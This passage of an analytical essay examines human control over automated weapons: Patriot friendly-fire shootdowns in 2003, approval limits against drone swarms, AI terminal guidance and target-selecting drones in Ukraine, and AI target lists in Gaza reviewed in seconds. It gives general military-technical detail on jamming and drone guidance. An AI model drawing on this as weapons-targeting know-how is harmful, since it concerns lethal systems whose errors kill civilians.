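Commanders wanted another check before any further launch, so they had the batteries put their launchers on standby. Patriot stayed in automatic mode and could pick a target but not fire at it. On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* from central Iraq. According to Hawley, radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, the officer running the engagement from the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers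 to ready."

The director meant this only as preparation, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its seeker as it neared the supposed missile, found White's jet instead and killed him.

US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a different account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). One battery mistook the jet for a missile and told the command post, which also marked it as a missile. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the command post ordered two launches. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers broke standard launch procedures, though the published summary did not say how.

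The two accounts differ on whether the command post ordered a launch or only readiness, and each suggests a different weakness. In Hawley's version, the standby arrangement was meant to restore human control, but it allowed a routine order to trigger the launch. In Central Command's version, people treated agreement between two similar systems as independent confirmation. In both versions, the people in charge believed they understood the situation and saw no reason to use their veto.

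An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command decided against disciplinary action.

The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get that permission, so the rule in effect made Patriot unusable. Luckily, there were no more ballistic missile attacks.

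### Why a crew struggles to use its veto

Patriot did its main job well in 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. But two of the 11 engagements by American units hit friendly aircraft, an 18% rate that Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, calls unacceptable.

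Two errors are few compared with the 41,000 flights that coalition aircraft made in those 30 days. But the board estimated that there were about 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile, so software that mistook one flight in 4,000 for a missile would produce about as many false targets as real ones. A crew with a veto has to notice those few errors among thousands of correct classifications.

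People are bad at this kind of watching. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's study, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley found that earlier tests had shown Patriot misclassifying aircraft, but crew training never properly covered this. The Army also tended to put inexperienced soldiers in key positions and drill them in routines. Its board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews with so little training.

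Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated. The official requirement for "positive human control" did little to prevent this, because the Army could meet it with not much more than "a warm body" at the console. The Army has since taught crews to question the system's classifications, but similar errors still occurred in tests when Hawley wrote in 2017, especially when events departed from the script.

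An Army briefing soon after the war recommended running Patriot manually, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), and the Defense Science Board also wanted more operator control. But neither Hawley nor the board thinks people can approve every shot, because a large missile attack would overwhelm them. Hawley also warns that operators who trust the system too little can interfere at the wrong moment. The board expects future wars to bring heavy missile attacks and skies full of friendly aircraft at the same time, which would make it hard to use automatic mode for the first and manual control for the second.

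Friendly fire also happens for reasons that have little to do with automation. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and nearly hit another. According to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, the Navy blamed too little joint training, poor cohesion in the carrier group and sailors who did not challenge a mistake forcefully enough.

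### Drone swarms and the arithmetic of approval

General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, argued in 2021 that drone swarms could make approval of each shot impossible. He imagined a hundred or more drones flying low and jamming radar so that defenders see them only at the last moment, and asked whether a person could make 100 separate decisions in that time. He also asked whether a human in the loop was necessary against an unmanned target. The Defense Post's *US General Suggests Human Control Over AI Not Always Possible* quotes a more cautious statement from him, that swarms make human control "not impossible, but harder".

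The rules of engagement at the time still did not allow this, as a Pentagon counter-drone official had confirmed two months earlier in ASDNews' *DOD Official Discusses Unmanned Aircraft Systems, Human Decision-Making, AI* (2021).

General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who commanded the defence of North America against air and missile attack, told the Senate that he wanted to move from humans "in the loop" to humans "on the loop", and complained that sometimes "the human is the loop". FedScoop's *AI needs humans ‘on the loop’ not ‘in the loop’* shows that he was talking largely about detecting attacks, including by hypersonic missiles, and thought AI was still far from ready to give the warning. His testimony is therefore weaker support for automatic fire than the phrase "on the loop" suggests.

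A simple calculation with made-up numbers shows the size of Murray's problem. If *n* operators each need *t* seconds per decision and have *W* seconds before the attack arrives, they can approve *nW/t* shots. With 60 seconds of warning and 10 seconds per decision, one operator can approve 6 shots. Stopping 100 drones with one shot each would take 17 operators, even if they divided the targets perfectly.

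| Warning time | Time per decision | Shots one operator can approve | Operators needed for 100 drones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 seconds | 10 seconds | 6 | 17 |
| 60 seconds | 5 seconds | 12 | 9 |
| 5 minutes | 10 seconds | 30 | 4 |
| 60 seconds | 60 seconds | 1 | 100 |

An operator can examine the same number of shots whether the job is to approve them or to veto them. If 100 drones attack within a minute, an operator who needs 10 seconds to judge whether a shot is a mistake can check only 6 shots. If every shot needs approval, the defence does not fire at the other 94 drones, and some of them get through. A system that fires unless the operator vetoes the shot is fast enough to engage those 94, but it does so without a human check.

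The last row of the table matches the situation of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, who had one track and a full minute to consider it. They still made the wrong decision, so adding operators or time helps only if the operators also have better information than the machine's label.

Commanders have other ways to ease the limit. They can approve a whole swarm as one target, with one decision covering 100 shots, though this becomes dangerous if a friendly aircraft is flying nearby. They can also place sensors further out to gain warning time. Better software would leave fewer mistakes to catch. Murray said experimental algorithms could recognise targets with about 98.8% accuracy, whereas the Army once passed tank gunners at 80%. That is a large improvement for a gunner facing enemy tanks, but an accuracy figure means little without knowing how many friendly objects are around. Although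 the tasks differ, an error rate of 1.2% applied to the 41,000 friendly flights over Iraq would mean nearly 500 misidentified flights.

### Whether the case for automatic fire extends to people

Even many critics of autonomous weapons tolerate automatic air defence. The targets are objects, the defended area is small, and the weapon fires automatically only for short periods. Murray himself made an exception for people, saying that a lethal effect on another human requires a human decision. This requirement is stricter than the directive, although Breaking Defense presented it as official policy.

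Limiting targets to objects helps because a missile's behaviour reveals a good deal about it. Something flying very fast towards a ship is probably a threat. Mistakes about unmanned objects also tend to do less harm. In February 2026, American border personnel near El Paso mistook metallic party balloons for cartel drones and hit them with a laser, according to The Cipher Brief. The incident led to an airspace closure, but the balloons had no crew. The rule that Patriot fires only at missiles could not protect the Tornado's crew once the software had misidentified their aircraft as a missile.

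None of this carries over well to systems that target people. A person's speed and direction reveal very little about whether they are attacking, fleeing or trying to surrender. Such a system would have to make these distinctions every time, whereas people are a concern in air defence mainly when the system misclassifies an aircraft.

Limits on area and duration carry over better to weapons used against people, at least in principle. An army could switch on an autonomous gun for ten minutes to protect a fenced border post during an assault, after checking that no civilians were inside the fence. The gun would meet both conditions and be purely defensive, but it could still kill a soldier who had just dropped a rifle. Most proposals for attacking people with autonomous weapons also go well beyond defending a fenced area, because the weapon has to go where the people are, often among civilians,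 and search for hours.

The 2003 record also weakens these two reasons within air defence. Patriot's defended areas lay under busy routes for friendly aircraft, and crews stood watch for weeks. Limits on where and when a system can fire automatically make it safer only if they keep friendly forces and civilians out of the area.

Defenders also have less choice about when to act, because the missile will hit if they hesitate. An attacker looking for enemy soldiers can usually wait, watch for longer or let a target go, so the time pressure that justifies automatic defence is often absent.

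### Counter-drone practice and the memos of autumn 2026

Small drones often appear only at close range (DefenseScoop, 2026). Some American bases are near cities and airports, where a missed shot or falling debris could hurt civilians. Brigadier General Matthew Ross directs Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's counter-drone work. In a June 2026 interview with CTC at West Point, a research centre at the US military academy, he described layers of cameras, radars and acoustic sensors placed beyond a base's perimeter to "increase our decision space". These sensors increase *W* in the calculation above.

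Many of the countermeasures do not destroy the drone. Crews can jam its radio link or take over its controls and land it. Ross prefers to find the pilot first. Jamming works less well on modified drones, so the task force is also investing in interceptor drones and testing lasers and microwave weapons. Ross still describes a person in an operations centre who has to identify the intruder and decide what to do. ExecutiveGov's *DOW Task Force Issues Updated Counter-UAS Guidance for Homeland Installations* reports that guidance Hegseth signed in December 2025 gave base commanders wider authority to respond.

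Hegseth went further in a memo dated 28 September 2026, which the Pentagon published on 2 October. The memo aims to speed up safety reviews and permission to use radio frequencies, and to cut software approvals for tested systems from months to days or weeks (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). Officials must treat delays as operational risks. A corrected version, issued on 5 November, removed references to a specific deputy general counsel and sent completed legal reviews through the task force's own legal adviser (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Also in November, five federal departments agreed on a process for evaluating counter-drone technology before deployment (Singsit, 2026, *US agencies form ‘whole-of-government’ pact to counter drone threats*).

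Vincent's reports on the two memos describe no change to who must approve a shot. Hegseth wants to speed up approvals to buy, connect and field equipment, so an operator who had to authorise each engagement before the memos still has to.

The memos could still affect human control indirectly. If faster safety reviews are also less thorough, crews will know less about how their systems fail. That lack of knowledge was a large part of the problem in 2003. The corrected memo also requires officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. Vincent mentions no similar requirement to record the risk of approving a request.

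## Drones in Ukraine that finish an attack without a radio link

Air defence crews gave up approving each shot because they had too little time. In Ukraine, the problem for drone pilots is that the enemy cuts their radio link to the weapon. A drone that can complete its attack without the link crosses the second threshold, because nobody can correct or stop it once the link has gone. Both armies now use such drones in large numbers, and in nearly all of them a person picks the target before the software takes over. Russia also appears to be using some that pick their own targets.

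### Why jamming stops a piloted drone, and what terminal guidance does about it

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small aircraft that a pilot steers by watching live video from its camera. The drone receives commands and sends video by radio. A jammer drowns out these signals by broadcasting strong noise on the same frequencies. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and drone makers, describes Russian jammers that cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres around a valuable vehicle or position. A pilot may fly most of the way without being jammed and then lose the drone on its final approach.

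Pilots would have trouble with the radio link even without Russian jammers. Hills and buildings block the signal, and Ukraine's own jammers often cut off Ukrainian drones. The signal can also lag by two or three seconds, which makes a fast vehicle very hard to hit.

With terminal guidance, the drone steers itself through the last part of the attack. In the VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian system, the pilot first flies to the area by video. If interference builds up on the way, the pilot can switch on a cruise mode that holds height, speed and direction until the drone is past it. The pilot then searches for a target, confirms it on the screen and locks on. The software tracks the target in the camera image and steers towards it. The pilot can still adjust the drone's course towards a weak spot in the armour while the link holds, but the drone continues the attack if the link is lost. The Kyiv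 Independent compares the technique to focus tracking in a digital camera.

Russia builds a simpler version into the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone made of foam and plywood. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, the software follows a moving object that stands out from its background, without classifying it as a tank or anything else. The target is therefore identified only when the operator chooses it.

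A drone that searches for its own target may look the same and have similar components, but the person's role in the attack is quite different.

| Type of drone | Who picks the target | Effect of jamming near the target | What nobody can correct after the link is lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remotely piloted | The pilot, on video | Usually ends the attack | Nothing, because the attack fails |
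| Terminal guidance | The pilot, on video, before the software takes over | Little | A change in the last stretch, such as a civilian walking up to the vehicle |
| Target-selecting | Software, from categories that people loaded before launch | Little, and there may be no link at all | The choice of target |

The American directive classes a drone with terminal guidance as semi-autonomous and one that selects its own targets as autonomous. In practice, they differ in how long the operator's information must stay accurate. One Ukrainian kit locks on from about a kilometre away, which a drone flying at 100 km/h would cover in 36 seconds. The instructions given to a drone that searches a district for targets may need to stay valid for an hour.

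Software can weaken the pilot's control over the choice of target even when the pilot still makes that choice. A Ukrainian user told Radio Svoboda, in *Знайшов* (Мартищенко), that the AI detects a target from a kilometre away and marks it with a square when the pilot may not see it at all. A pilot who locks on to that square without seeing the target has formally selected it, but is relying on the software's identification.

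Distance is a better reason than jamming to let software choose targets. Jamming alone is a weak reason because terminal guidance already defeats a jammer beside the target. According to Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russian long-range weapons, hitting moving targets far behind the front normally takes satellite links or a chain of relays. An army without these can strike only places whose coordinates it already knows, unless the weapon finds the target itself.

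### How much guidance improves the hit rate

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. Operators told its researchers that without it, small, cheap FPV drones usually succeed on 10–15% of missions, but highly skilled pilots reach 30–50%. On these numbers, autonomous navigation would roughly double an expert's success rate and multiply an ordinary pilot's by about five or more. The summary figure of "three to four times" fits only if the success rate without it is near 20%.

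CSIS also says that a unit can often destroy a target with one or two guided drones where it once needed eight or nine. This adds little evidence because it follows roughly from the hit rates. At a 12% success rate, a hit takes about eight drones on average, and at 75% it takes between one and two.

All of this evidence comes from interviews, some of them with people who sell the equipment. A proper test would send guided and unguided drones against similar targets under similar jamming, with pilots of equal skill. A success rate counted from lock-on will be much higher than one counted from launch, because it leaves out every drone that never found a target. A "hit" here means landing within what operators call a reasonable radius, so a tank counted as hit may be damaged but still working.

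Pilots disagree about how good the technology is. One told Reuters that a 20-kilometre strike on an apparent tank would have been impossible without it (*Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, 2025). Another, whose unit had tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press it was "raw, unfinished tech" that struggled with vehicles on uneven ground. The second pilot expected more from drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. A cable can't be jammed and keeps the pilot in control until impact, though its weight reduces range and payload.

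The improvement is probably real, since the Ukrainian military has kept buying AI-enhanced drones. In 2024 it began purchasing 10,000 of them, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine built that year. Trench Art dates the large-scale use of AI guidance to 2025 for short-range FPV drones and 2026 for longer-range ones. In March 2025 Breaking Defense reported an estimate that Ukraine wanted guidance on half the drones it bought that year. If half the drones hit three or four times as often and the rest stay the same, a fleet of equal size scores two to two and a half times as many hits, far less than the twelve-fold increase in killing power that Breaking Defense calculated.

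### Three to six people for one drone

Hitting a target with a single FPV drone takes three to six people, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 CSIS paper. Each drone needs its own pilot. Someone else watches the sensor and electronic warfare feeds, an engineer prepares the explosive, and a commander decides whether to attack.

Terminal guidance leaves this crew mostly unchanged, because a pilot still has to fly each drone until it locks on to its target. It makes the crew more productive and its pilots easier to replace. Soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day.

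The larger reduction in personnel would come from having one person direct many drones. As the paper describes it, ten drones attacking together need ten pilots and three other people. If one operator could direct all the drones, the total would fall from 13 to 4, and for a hundred drones it would in theory fall from 103 to 4. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs the Ukrainian developer The Fourth Law, hopes that full autonomy could multiply Ukraine's FPV forces "by a factor of 100", according to the Kyiv Independent. He told the BBC that a soldier would eventually only have to press a button in a smartphone app (*The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*).

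A hundredfold gain requires more than replacing pilots. People still have to build the drones, carry them to the front and arm them, and one engineer can't arm a hundred in the time it takes to arm one. If a commander must also decide on each attack separately, the number of decisions one person can make limits the gain, as it does in missile defence. The full gain therefore depends on approving attacks in batches or carrying them out without approval, so it is a much stronger motive than jamming for taking people out of the loop.

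Armies can keep soldiers off the battlefield without using autonomous weapons. In December 2024 Ukraine attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but people operated all the machines remotely.

### Whether the V2U chooses its own targets

*Defining Autonomy* contradicts itself on whether Russia has fielded fully autonomous systems. It says that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy" (autonomy on board the weapon), and that Russia has come closest with a drone called the V2U. Several pages later, it says Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine".

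Part of the conflict comes from using two standards of autonomy. In the paper, end-to-end autonomy means that a drone receives a goal, plans its own route, navigates without satellites, finds the target and chooses how to strike it. Under the American directive, a weapon only has to select and engage targets without further intervention. A drone that follows a route drawn by a person and then attacks a truck of its own choosing would meet only the American standard.

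The V2U is less certain to pass even the second test than the paper implies. Ukrainian military intelligence first spotted the drone at an event in Kazan in September 2024 and published details of it in June 2025. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) treated the report as significant "if true". The drone carries a warhead of up to 3 kilograms over 40 to 60 kilometres, and an American Nvidia Jetson Orin computer runs its software. It navigates by comparing the camera's view with stored photographs of the terrain. Operators of the early version could also take manual control through a Ukrainian mobile SIM card, according to United24 Media.

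CSIS reports in its study of Russia that V2U drones intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems, but those intercepted in October and November had none. This is good evidence that nobody could steer or stop the later drones. It doesn't show how they picked a target, because a drone flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need a modem either.

CSIS bases its account of how V2Us choose targets partly on an incident in May 2025, when seven of them reportedly left their planned route after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. But drones recovered a month later still had modems, so an operator may have ordered the diversion. CSIS also suggests that V2Us recognise one another by markings painted on their wings, but acknowledges that this is an inference. Calibre Defence found the targeting hard to assess because it was unclear what the developers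 had trained the drone to attack.

A drone with no link at all would provide better evidence. Investigators would need its list of target categories, a flight log showing what it detected before it dived, and a comparison between the point of impact and the programmed destination. If the log showed the drone turning away from its programmed destination toward an object it had detected, that would settle the narrower question. The broader claim would need proof that the drone also planned its own route and method of attack.

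The closest case so far is a Molniya drone that exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Kramer reported the strike for The New York Times in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the evidence. About six drones flew together. They had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none transmitted a radio signal. On the unencrypted computer, Ukrainian experts found terrain images and code listing the kinds of target the drone could recognise.

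They concluded that an operator had sent the drone to that petrol station and that the software then looked for propane tanks. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded there. Kateryna Bondar, who co-wrote *Defining Autonomy*, said these were the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone using an autonomous system.

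The evidence for this case comes from only one side in the war, and the wreckage that reporters photographed belonged to other drones. It is also debatable whether the software selected the target. If the petrol station was the target, a person chose it, and the software only chose where to hit it. Whoever sent the bomb to a petrol station in a city had already put civilians in danger.

Russia probably fields weapons that meet the directive's definition, but the public evidence supports a narrow kind of target selection, within an area that a person has chosen. Nothing published so far supports end-to-end autonomy. More recent reports suggest wider use. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, writes that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with autonomously guided drones, and that some Russian designs can find and select targets without an operator.

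A drone company's chief executive described a single Ukrainian test in which quadcopters flew to a stretch of the front and switched to a "Terminator mode" to attack anything they found there. Toggweiler, in *Ukraine*, dates the test to about two years before its disclosure in 2026. There was apparently no video. Piloted drones later found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, and the testers inferred that the quadcopters had killed them, according to *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). The testers could not have known whether the quadcopters had also attacked someone trying to surrender.

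### Delta and the work people still do

Ukraine uses around 400 types of drone, and drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides. Ukrainian units track them with software called Delta. Volunteers began it in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in the Donbas, and it grew as units asked for more. It now combines reports from reconnaissance drones, commercial satellites, acoustic sensors, allied intelligence and civilians who send sightings through a chatbot. Units also use it to keep drones out of each other's way, tell friend from foe, stream video with AI analysis and exchange secure messages.

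Delta contributes most to the finding and fixing stages of the kill chain. AI can mark a vehicle in the video, and the shared map shows other units where it is. People still fly most of the drones, judge whether the marked object is worth attacking, choose the weapon and make the final decision. The pilot then has to find the same object again and lock on. Onboard software takes over only for the last part of the engagement.

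Custom and policy keep people in these roles more than clear law does. Ukraine had no legal definition of an autonomous weapon when CSIS studied its forces. Company representatives told New Scientist that the government bans AI in the final stage of an interception. The ban presumably applies to letting software choose targets rather than to terminal guidance, which Ukrainian units use openly. Yet former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said that Ukrainian forces are testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI may take the lead in battlefield decisions as early as 2027 (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*).

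### The comparison with the first nuclear weapon

CSIS makes a very large claim about software like Delta. It argues that being first to build a nuclear weapon gave one country a strategic lead that lasted a generation, and that the first country to build software to coordinate autonomous warfare will hold "a comparable kind of advantage" in speed, scale and tempo. CSIS reasons that cheap drones supply the numbers, but only software can make thousands of them act as one force.

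The war so far gives little support to this claim. According to the CSIS paper, Ukraine moved first, and Russian military theorists have named Delta as a clear Ukrainian advantage. Delta has helped Ukraine keep fighting a larger enemy, but it has not ended the war. CSIS could fairly reply that Delta does not yet make decisions across the whole kill chain, but then the claim depends on a system nobody has built. An expert at RUSI, a London defence institute, credits Ukraine's recent improvement less to drones than to combining them better with infantry and artillery (RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine*). That supports the paper's case for coordination, but not for autonomy.

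The nuclear comparison is also historically weak. The American monopoly lasted only four years, until the Soviet test of 1949, even though building a bomb took rare materials and enormous factories. The Jetson Orin is a civilian product that costs a few hundred dollars, and Nvidia says it cannot trace resold units. A basic Molniya reportedly cost about $300 at first. Russia launched some 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, compared with about 400 Lancets, an older loitering munition priced at around $50,000. Low cost makes mass attacks possible for both sides.

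Each side also copies the other quickly. CSIS found that an enemy can replicate drone hardware within weeks, though encryption protects the software for longer. Russia is building an equivalent of Delta, called Svod. In March 2025 Bondar still considered Ukraine ahead in this technology, as she said in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*. By September 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Zelenskyy, was saying that Russia had overtaken Ukraine in AI drones. The Russian state outlet RT repeated his claim in *Такие технологии Россия применяет давно* (Скубей 2026), and an adviser who wants more investment may have reason to exaggerate. Even so, Ukraine's lead was open to dispute after eighteen months, so it does not look like one that would last a generation.

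Defences also adapt. Dummy targets become more useful as jammers lose their effect, and LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) discusses them. Ukrainian engineers respond by retraining their recognition software on new footage, which gives the other side a reason to change its decoys. When a drone attacks without a link, no pilot can look again at a suspected decoy or ask someone about it, so the drone has only the training it had at launch.

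How much misidentification matters depends on what an army is willing to hit. The Molfar study argues that even a 25% error rate would be acceptable to an attacker with enough drones. If 250 of a thousand drones hit the wrong targets, a military that disregards civilian casualties might still consider the attack worthwhile because of the other 750. The same error rate would do more harm to Ukraine, because many of its targets are in occupied Ukrainian towns.

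## Target lists in Gaza and the value of a quick human check

In the war in Gaza that began in October 2023, Israeli officers approved air strikes with the help of software that suggested targets. The Israeli military and its critics agree on this, but they disagree about how carefully the officers checked the suggestions. The software did not fire weapons itself, so it was a decision-support system, and a human was in the loop throughout. If the critics are right, many approvals took seconds and could not have caught most of the software's mistakes, which would make this a case of the third threshold, a review too short to matter.

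Much of the public evidence comes from two investigations by +972 Magazine, an online magazine run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, and its Hebrew sister publication Local Call. Their main sources are Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously.

### From data to a strike

Habsora, or "the Gospel" in English, is software that recommends buildings as targets. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in November 2023, draws on accounts from seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. By their account, the software processes far more surveillance data than human staff could and recommends sites such as the home of a suspected militant. Staff then prepare a target file, which includes an estimate of how many civilians the strike would kill. A general directive limits that number. Under "Collateral Damage 5", for example, officers could strike any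 target whose file predicted five or fewer civilian deaths. A person looks over each target before the attack but, according to one former officer, "need not spend a lot of time" on it.

The military said publicly in November 2023 that Habsora produces targets "at a fast pace" while keeping harm to non-combatants to a minimum. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the army's AI-based targeting unit had produced 100 new targets a day in the 2021 fighting, whereas staff had at times produced 50 a year in Gaza. In the first 35 days of the new war the military struck 15,000 targets, or about 430 a day, compared with about 120 a day at most in 2014.

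Software doesn't explain all of that increase. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, retells an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting two days into the war. The chief of staff reported 1,500 targets struck, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. He was told that the army did not have that many approved targets. Ben Daniel, a harsh critic of the war, argues that AI closed this gap. The story suggests that approved targets were scarce, but raising the limit on civilian deaths also makes more targets eligible, with or without AI.

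Lavender, the second system, marks people. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, drew on six intelligence officers who had served in the war and described the process in roughly these steps:

1. The military gave the software data on known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it learned which features they shared. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, gives examples of such features, including frequent changes of phone and membership of a WhatsApp group with a known militant.
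2. The software compared these features with surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100.
3. Officers set the score above which a person became a potential target. On days when they ran short of targets, they lowered it.
4. An officer checked that the marked person was a man, sometimes by listening to a voice. The armed wings were thought to have no women, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake.
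5. Other programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", tracked the marked men and alerted an officer when one entered his family's home.
6. Officers compared the expected civilian deaths with the current limit and chose a bomb, usually an unguided one for a junior militant.
7. Aircraft struck the house, often at night. Sometimes the man had already left, because nobody had checked again.

The officers said that Lavender was at first only an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90% belonged to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the list without looking at the intelligence behind each name. One senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., spent about 20 seconds on each target and said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

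### The military's denial and the evidence since

The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) publishes the military's full response. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) describe Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence about members of armed groups, not a list of people confirmed as eligible for attack. They deny using AI to identify terrorists or to predict who is one. They say their directives require an analyst to examine each target independently, and that commanders must weigh military advantage against civilian harm for each strike individually. They deny that commanders made this assessment by category, or that there was any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

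Both accounts could be partly true, since officers under pressure may skip an examination that a directive requires. But Abraham's sources said the army had authorised them to skip it, so the two sides disagree about the orders as well as what officers did. They also contradict each other on civilian deaths. Two sources described fixed limits of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for any junior militant in the early weeks, which is a judgement by category of target.

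The denial is least convincing on prediction. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, and said his staff rank the results and set a threshold. That sounds very much like predicting who is a militant. But he also stressed that people make the decisions, and he spoke before the war, so the lecture is not conclusive evidence of how officers used the tool during it.

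Outside researchers have not had access to the systems, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* says that nobody can fully verify the reports without it, but finds that the evidence points to speed more than accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools used in Gaza and concluded that they rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that found that Lavender violates humanitarian law.

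*NAZA*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor based on 24 anonymous testimonies, revived the dispute in September 2026. Its title is the Hebrew acronym for the civilian deaths expected from a strike. The IDF replied that nobody could verify who the witnesses were or whether they had served. Later that month a military official said that targeting has seven stages and that the interviewees had all worked in the first, according to i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA* (2026). The Guardian, which released the film, answers that some of them took part in the final approval of strikes and that it checked their testimony against leaked classified documents. The i24NEWS article adds that, as of 7 December, the military had not said how often officers overrode the AI tools.

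The reviewers' rejection rate would be more useful than further testimony from either side. If the software was wrong about 10% of names, careful reviewers should have rejected about that many. A rejection rate of 1% would mean they missed most of the errors, however many stages the process had.

### 37,000 names at 20 seconds each

Abraham's sources said that Lavender marked about 37,000 people at its peak. Checking each of them for 20 seconds would take one person roughly 206 hours, or about five weeks of work. If 10% of the marks were wrong, about 3,700 people were wrongly on the list before any correction.

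The number of errors left after the check depends on which ones it can catch. B. said that most of the errors came from a militant giving his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man, and confirming that the target was male can't detect any of those. If mistakes instead fell equally on men and women, the check would remove half of them and leave 1,850.

These figures illustrate the problem but are not an estimate of how many people died by mistake. The military did not necessarily attack all 37,000 people who were marked. The 20-second figure comes from one officer's description of one step, which was followed by an assessment of civilian harm. The military disputes the whole account.

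The 10% estimate is also uncertain. With a sample of 400 names, chance alone could put the true error rate anywhere from about 7% to 13%, or 2,600 to 4,800 people. The estimate applies only to the threshold in force when staff took the sample. Lowering the threshold adds people who resemble known militants less closely, so the error rate probably rises. B. recalled periods when a broader definition brought in police and civil defence workers. Another source said that the training data had included civil defence workers, which made the software more likely to mark civilians who communicated in similar ways.

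The size of Hamas is another reason to doubt the 10% error rate. Israel estimated that Hamas had around 30,000 members in Gaza. If 90% of the marks were right, Lavender had correctly identified 33,300 members of Hamas and the smaller Islamic Jihad, which would be nearly all of them. That would be remarkable because, according to B., Israel had not routinely tracked junior fighters before the war. It seems more likely that the error rate was higher when the list was longest, or that the definition of a member had become very loose.

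The error rate counts only people wrongly identified as militants. Its largest omission is the family and anyone else in the house of a man whom the software identified correctly. A reviewer who caught all 3,700 errors would have done nothing to protect them, because their safety depended on the limit for civilian deaths, which commanders set.

One argument for the quick check is that there was no time for a longer one. An intelligence officer defended the practice to Abraham by saying that nobody has time in war to investigate every target, and the commander of Unit 8200 wrote in a book that people are a "bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. The Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point, cites reporting that Lavender produced the 37,000 names within six weeks. Kochavi said that the army's targeting unit had hundreds of officers and soldiers, so it is reasonable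 to ask how much checking 100 analysts could have done.

| Time per name | Total for 37,000 names | Share of each of 100 analysts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | 2 hours |
| 5 minutes | 3,083 hours | 31 hours |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 hours | 185 hours |

Checking each name for half an hour would have taken each analyst less than four and a half hours a day over six weeks. The analysts had other work, and half an hour may be too little to establish who someone is. Still, if the reported numbers are roughly right, they could have spent far longer than 20 seconds on each name. The officer who cited the lack of time also thought that a junior militant did not justify the effort, and accepted that civilians would die by mistake as a result. By his account, the short review was at least partly a choice about priorities.

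### Formal and effective approval

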